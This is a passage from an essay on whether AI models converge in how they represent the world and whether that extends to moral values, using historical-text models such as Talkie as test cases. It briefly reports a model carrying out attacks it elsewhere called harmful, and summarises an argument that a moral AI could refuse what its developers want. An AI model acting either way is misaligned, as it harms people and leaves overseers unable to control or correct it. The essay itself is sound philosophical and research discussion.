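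Researchers can't compare the activations of two networks number by number, because each network arranges its information in its own way. They can check whether both networks treat the same things as similar. Huh and colleagues took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of k nearest neighbours of item i in models A and B, the score for that item is

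|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

For example, a photograph of a sheepdog might have the caption "a sheepdog at work". If three of the ten images nearest to the photograph in the vision model have captions that are among the ten nearest to its caption in the language model, the score is 0.3. The average score over all items was higher for language models that predicted text better. Huh and colleagues suggest that few representations are good enough for many tasks, so networks that can do more tasks have fewer ways to differ.

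According to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), models trained on the same data may become more alike just because they get better at learning its quirks. That is much less likely when one model has seen only pictures and the other only words, which is why the comparison between pictures and text matters.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs of pictures and captions, so that a picture of a dog might come with a caption about a bridge, and measured how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but models still tended to represent the same items as close neighbours.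 They call this more modest claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that models agree closely even on nearest neighbours. The original test used only 1,024 pictures, so an item's nearest neighbour might be nothing like it. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the average score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, a vision model might match a car with another car seen from the same angle, while a language model matches it with a car of the same make. They conclude that the models share broad categories but not fine distinctions.

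The dispute is still open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that we should separate which items are related from how far apart they are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think the critics disagree largely because they apply tests of different strictness. They show that the correction Gröger and colleagues used can itself remove a trend, so models may yet be converging in overall structure. They also attribute at least part of the fall from 0.135 to a harder test, since an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a collection of 15 million than in one of 1,024. That is true, but Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept agreeing as the collection grew, so models can pass the harder test.

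*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) agrees that models' representations align but denies that this gives us any reason to believe in a deeper, Platonic reality behind the data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the similarity may come from chance correlations.

### From objects to values

*Utility Engineering* suggests that models' values may be converging in the same way as their representations of the world. But a burglar and a police officer can have the same map of a town and different goals. Two models could represent Tom's promise, his friend's illness and the trip to the cinema in the same way but give them different moral weight.

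A realist could reply that wrongness is also part of the reality that models represent. But so are people's opinions. A network with a perfect statistical model of reality would represent the fact that people condemn broken promises, just as it would represent that people in some countries take off their shoes indoors. It would do so whether or not there were any further fact about which promises we ought to keep.

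Physical objects are different because they affect the data by several routes. A sheepdog reflects light into a camera, and it also leads someone to write "sheepdog". Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes an even clearer case, in which seven separately trained models of materials all organised the chemical elements in the same periodic pattern. The behaviour of atoms is enough to explain that pattern, so chemists' opinions are a poor explanation of it.

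Tom's act reaches the data in a much more limited way. A camera in the cinema would record a man watching a film, but not that he had made a promise, let alone that breaking it was wrong. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that different sources may capture different information and so may never lead to the same representation. To extend their hypothesis to values, a realist needs the further premise that moral facts affect the data other than through people's opinions about them.

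Naturalists can accept this premise, but non-naturalists can't easily do so, because they usually think that moral facts cause nothing. If wrongness is damage to trust, for example, it should affect who lends money to whom and who stops answering whose calls. Researchers could train one model on records of such behaviour, without moral commentary, and another on ordinary text, then apply the nearest-neighbour test to both on a set of acts. If both models grouped extortion with betrayal but not with a harmless breach of etiquette, naturalists could say that our moral words correspond to a real pattern in how acts affect people. But expressivists would expect much the same result, because people tend to disapprove of what damages their lives.

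## Tests that reduce dependence on modern human text

If twenty models learned from the same web pages, their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than one model's answer. Models that learned from something else would provide better evidence. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) point out that all modern models are closely related because they learned from the web, either directly or through text that other models wrote. They ask how much of what we think we know about language models is really about that one dataset.

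### Models trained on old text

Levine and colleagues trained Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and amount of computation, so differences between the two models should come from their training text. Some of those differences come from scanning errors, which garble much of the old text, rather than from the outlook of the period. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models learned from conventionally scanned pages only 30 per cent as efficiently as from copies that people had transcribed. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent.

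Researchers at the University of Zurich are building Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models. According to daily.dev, a news site for software developers, they train the models from scratch on 80 billion tokens of historical data, with cutoffs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. The 1946 model's training data covers both world wars, which should be absent from the 1913 model's data.

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) goes back much further, with models for each of the nine centuries from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. However, the researchers made these models by taking two sizes of Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, and training them further on each century's writings. The thirteenth-century models therefore started out with information about the abolition of slavery.

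It's unclear how much of the modern training survives this. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on passages from 1905 to 1914. The resulting prose fooled a program that dates text by its style, but when experts were given one real period passage and three models' answers, they picked the real passage 56 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30 per cent. Qiu and colleagues used far more historical text, but a model could still lose its modern style while keeping its modern moral views.

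Qiu and colleagues also build an assumption about progress into their scoring. They give each model a 19-dimensional moral profile based on its answers to 5,104 questions. In one challenge, an algorithm receives data on people's preferences in earlier centuries and scores well if its own profile is close to those of later centuries. This may be a sensible engineering target, but it treats later values as better by definition. If slavery had spread during those centuries instead of ending, the same formula would have rewarded an algorithm for predicting that people would accept it.

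Talkie is less exposed to modern text, but not completely free of it. Levine and colleagues found that it contains some information about the Second World War and the division of Germany, because their filter missed some later documents. They began its post-training with material from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, a smaller early version wrote in listicles. If a modern judge can pass on this style, it can probably pass on some moral attitudes too. Levine and colleagues hope eventually to use their own models trained on old text as the judges.

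### What Talkie says about right and wrong

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) measured Talkie's moral views in *Time Machine Experiments*, although they mainly wanted to know whether talking to the model changes people's picture of the past. They turned 12 questions from old opinion surveys into unfinished sentences for the model to complete. One was about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support the household. Talkie and GPT-5.5 gave opposing answers to ten of the 12. One of Talkie's answers was that marriages between people of different races are unsuccessful because racial differences are "hostile to harmony".

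This fits the idea that models take their moral views from their training text, but it is weak evidence about how widely such models disagree. Yakura and colleagues chose contested subjects, such as abortion, contraception and the death penalty, so the result doesn't extend to murder or broken promises. GPT-5.5 is also more capable than Talkie and had different post-training. In 94 of its first 300 answers, it commented on the question instead of taking a position, so the researchers made it choose a side. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that Talkie's modern twin would allow a closer comparison.

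Talkie may not represent its own period well either. Its verdicts agreed with the oldest available polls on only five of eight questions, though those polls date from after 1930. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark paper for historical models, warns that a model of old texts may not capture how their writers thought, and that the written record is a biased sample. This is a serious problem for historians, but it matters less for the convergence hypothesis, which needs reasoners with different starting points, whether or not those match what most people believed in 1930.

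Models trained on old text in other languages also reproduce the prejudices of their sources. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918. When researchers prompted the smaller model with a period phrase about "the Jewish question", it produced the hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. When given a neutral opening, the larger model wrote a birth notice.

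None of these studies tests whether a model gives up such views when it reflects on them, and no other published study seems to have tested this.

### An experiment on the marriage bar

In 1930, many schools and offices dismissed women when they married. Suppose researchers ask Talkie and its modern twin many times, in varied wordings, whether this is fair. Each model then gives the best reasons on both sides, looks for conflicts with its other judgments, and debates the question with a copy of itself. The researchers supply no arguments, because those would introduce modern views. Finally, they repeat the original question. The project's model page, talkie-lm, lists the twin only as a base model, so the researchers would first have to give both models the same post-training.

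A realist who accepts the convergence hypothesis, and thinks the later view is correct, should expect Talkie to move towards it and the twin to stay roughly where it was. The twin's role is to show how far answers move for other reasons. Suppose that reflection merely confuses a model, so that it answers at random half the time. If Talkie originally approved of the dismissals in 80 per cent of its answers, its approval rate becomes

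0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.65.

Talkie seems to have moved 15 points towards the modern view. But if the twin started at 10 per cent, the same confusion raises its approval to 30 per cent, which is 20 points towards the 1930 view. So Talkie's move is impressive only if it is clearly larger than the twin's, whichever way the twin moved, and the twin started at least as far from 50 per cent. Random answering also can't take a model past 50 per cent, so a fall from 80 to 30 per cent would need another explanation.

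The figures below are invented, but they show how the main outcomes differ.

| Talkie's approval (%) | Twin's approval (%) | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 80 → 30 | 10 → 8 | Talkie can reason from old text to the later view |
| 80 → 78 | 10 → 9 | Each model keeps the view it learned, or neither reflects well |
| 80 → 65 | 10 → 30 | Reflection makes answers more random |
| 80 → 82 | 10 → 60 | Reflection favours the older view |

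The first outcome would support the convergence hypothesis. It would also challenge Mackie's idea that people's moral views simply follow their way of life, because Talkie's text records a society in which most wives had no paid job. But a constructivist like Street could expect the same result if writers in 1930 already valued fairness and independence and the later view follows from those values. A relativist could say that Talkie had applied the code of 1930 more carefully than most people did at the time.

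The second outcome would be only weak evidence against convergence, because it could result from Talkie's poor reasoning. When Yakura and colleagues told Talkie to avoid circular reasons, it copied words from the instruction into its answers and kept giving circular reasons. Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on old text could learn to write computer programs from a few examples. The only correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign.

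In the last case, a realist could conclude that the modern view is mistaken, but most people would rather blame the experiment. Researchers should decide in advance what they would accept as a fair test. If they reject every result that favours the older view, the experiment can only measure how closely models come to agree with the researchers after reflection.

### Dissent in the old corpus

Even a large move by Talkie might not come from its own reasoning, because some people in its period had already rejected the practice. John Stuart Mill attacked the legal subordination of wives in 1869, and campaigners for women's rights published a great deal before 1931. A base model can continue a campaigner's essay as readily as an employer's letter, and some of this flexibility may survive post-training. Asking Talkie for careful argument might just switch it from imitating one kind of writer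 to imitating the other. This is more likely if people who accept a custom seldom defend it at length, because its critics would then have written most of the sustained argument about it.

Researchers could delete the critics' writings from the training data and retrain the model, although traces of the critics' arguments would remain in other people's replies. Researchers could also choose a practice that had fewer critics in print, such as punishing people for homosexual acts.

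Another test could use reforms that later generations rejected. Many educated reformers of the 1920s wanted to sterilise people they considered unfit to have children. If reflection draws Talkie towards any cause with eloquent advocates, Talkie should become more favourable to compulsory sterilisation as well as to married women's employment. If it turned against both sterilisation and the dismissal of married women, imitation of reformers would be a less convincing explanation, though still possible, because eugenics had eloquent critics too.

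Ranke-4B's series of cutoffs could help here. If models with later cutoffs moved further on a question, and criticism of the practice had grown over the same years, the criticism would probably be responsible. If the 1913 model moved as far as the 1946 model, the criticism would look less important.

### Other traditions, and no text at all

Talkie and a modern model are far from independent, because modern text draws on English text from before 1931 and many old books are now on the web. A model trained on text from another tradition would share less with either. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model with a deliberate knowledge cutoff. If this model and one trained on English text from the same period started with different views of a practice and reached the same verdict through reflection, shared text would be a poor explanation for their agreement. Street could still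 say that Chinese and English writers inherited similar values from the same distant ancestors.

Removing human text would not solve this. Researchers could start with simulated agents that act at random, let them learn by interacting, and see whether they came to keep agreements and punish cheats. But if they did, that would show that such behaviour is useful, which Street already accepts. Without moral language, it would also be hard to tell whether the agents thought cheating was wrong or merely avoided partners who cheated.

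### Why mathematics is different

A model trained on human text can go beyond what people already know. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed it with computer checks, described in his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

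Claude had learned mathematics from human writing, but nobody had written this proof for it to copy. People who distrust Claude can verify the result by running the checker themselves.

A computer can check whether the conclusion of a moral argument follows from its stated premises, but not whether those premises are true. Lean, a proof checker, doesn't test the axioms of mathematics either, but mathematicians mostly agree about which axioms to use, whereas moral disputes are often about the premises.

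The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, may be a closer parallel to a moral dispute. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute it, so no system, however capable, could settle it from those axioms. Philosophers disagree about whether it has an answer. Disputed moral questions might be similar. A realist can still insist that they have answers, but then people would have no obvious way to recognise a model that had found them. A model that went beyond human moral opinion might look mistaken, as a critic of the marriage bar would have looked to many employers in 1930.

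Coherence is the most obvious substitute for a proof checker. People who talked to Talkie in Yakura and colleagues' experiment often pointed out that it endorsed equality in the abstract but not in its judgments about particular groups. Suppose it accepts two claims:

1. Every adult should be free to take any honest job.
2. A married woman whose husband can support her should not take a job.

Talkie could accept or reject each claim, and of the four combinations, coherence rules out only accepting both. Most people today would keep the first claim and drop the second, but coherence doesn't favour that choice. Someone in 1930 could have dropped the first instead, perhaps replacing it with a principle about people who have to support themselves.

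Coherence among one model's judgments is also weak evidence that they are true, because they all come from much the same text. Agreement between models that share sources is weak evidence for the same reason. A model's judgments can be perfectly coherent and still be false, though incoherence can show that the model has made a mistake.

### Intelligence and goals

Some people expect more from superhuman systems than from Talkie. They think a sufficiently capable system would discover moral truths and adopt them, whatever its developers had trained it to want. The standard reason for doubt is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a system could be better at all of these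 than any human and still care only about counting grains of sand.

Bostrom's thesis is compatible with realism. There may be moral facts that the sand-counter knows and ignores. Even if knowing a moral fact always brought some motivation, the desire to count sand could be stronger. If moral facts motivate only fully rational agents, a brilliant planner might not be fully rational in that sense. The thesis does conflict with the claim that intelligence guarantees both the discovery of moral truths and an overriding motivation to act on them.

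*Against Coercion* argues that forced control by developers could also hinder good behaviour, because autonomous agents would not willingly preserve norms that others use to suppress them. If so, a system that knows the moral truth might still behave badly because of how people treat it. One could reply that moral truth might condemn such control, so a system could be perfectly moral and still refuse to do what its developers want.

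The evidence from current models mostly favours Bostrom's thesis. Mythos 5 carried out attacks that it called harmful when asked separately, and Del Pinal and colleagues gave versions of one model different ethical outlooks by changing a few hundred training examples. But the thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. Systems that learn from human writing may usually acquire human concerns along with their abilities, so that minds that care only about counting sand are possible but rare. Current models may also have reflected too little for anyone to know where longer reflection would take them.

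In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) gives reasons to think that the conclusions of philosophical reflection depend partly on its starting point. He compares our intuitions to training data that cover a limited range of familiar cases. Philosophers extend these intuitions to unfamiliar cases by looking for a reflective equilibrium between intuitions and principles. But they can disagree about which way of reconciling the two to endorse, and even about the standards of consistency.

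Two AI systems could agree about every familiar case and disagree about a new one, just as two rules can fit the numbers 2, 4, 8 but continue them differently. Doubling gives 16 next, while adding 2, then 4, then 6 gives 14. Systems that began with different intuitions would have even more room to diverge. A realist can say that at most one of the systems is right, but would need some way to tell which.

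Carlsmith wants AI systems to do "human-like philosophy", meaning the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to be capable of it, but is more concerned about whether they will be disposed to do it. He thinks this may need especially careful work if ethics is harder to evaluate than other conceptual research, or if ethics is specific to humans rather than objectively correct. Mathematicians can check a machine's proof in the same way however the machine found it, so they don't need to ask for human-like number theory. If Talkie and its twin each resolved every conflict among their own moral judgments and still disagreed about married women's work, no such check could settle the disagreement.
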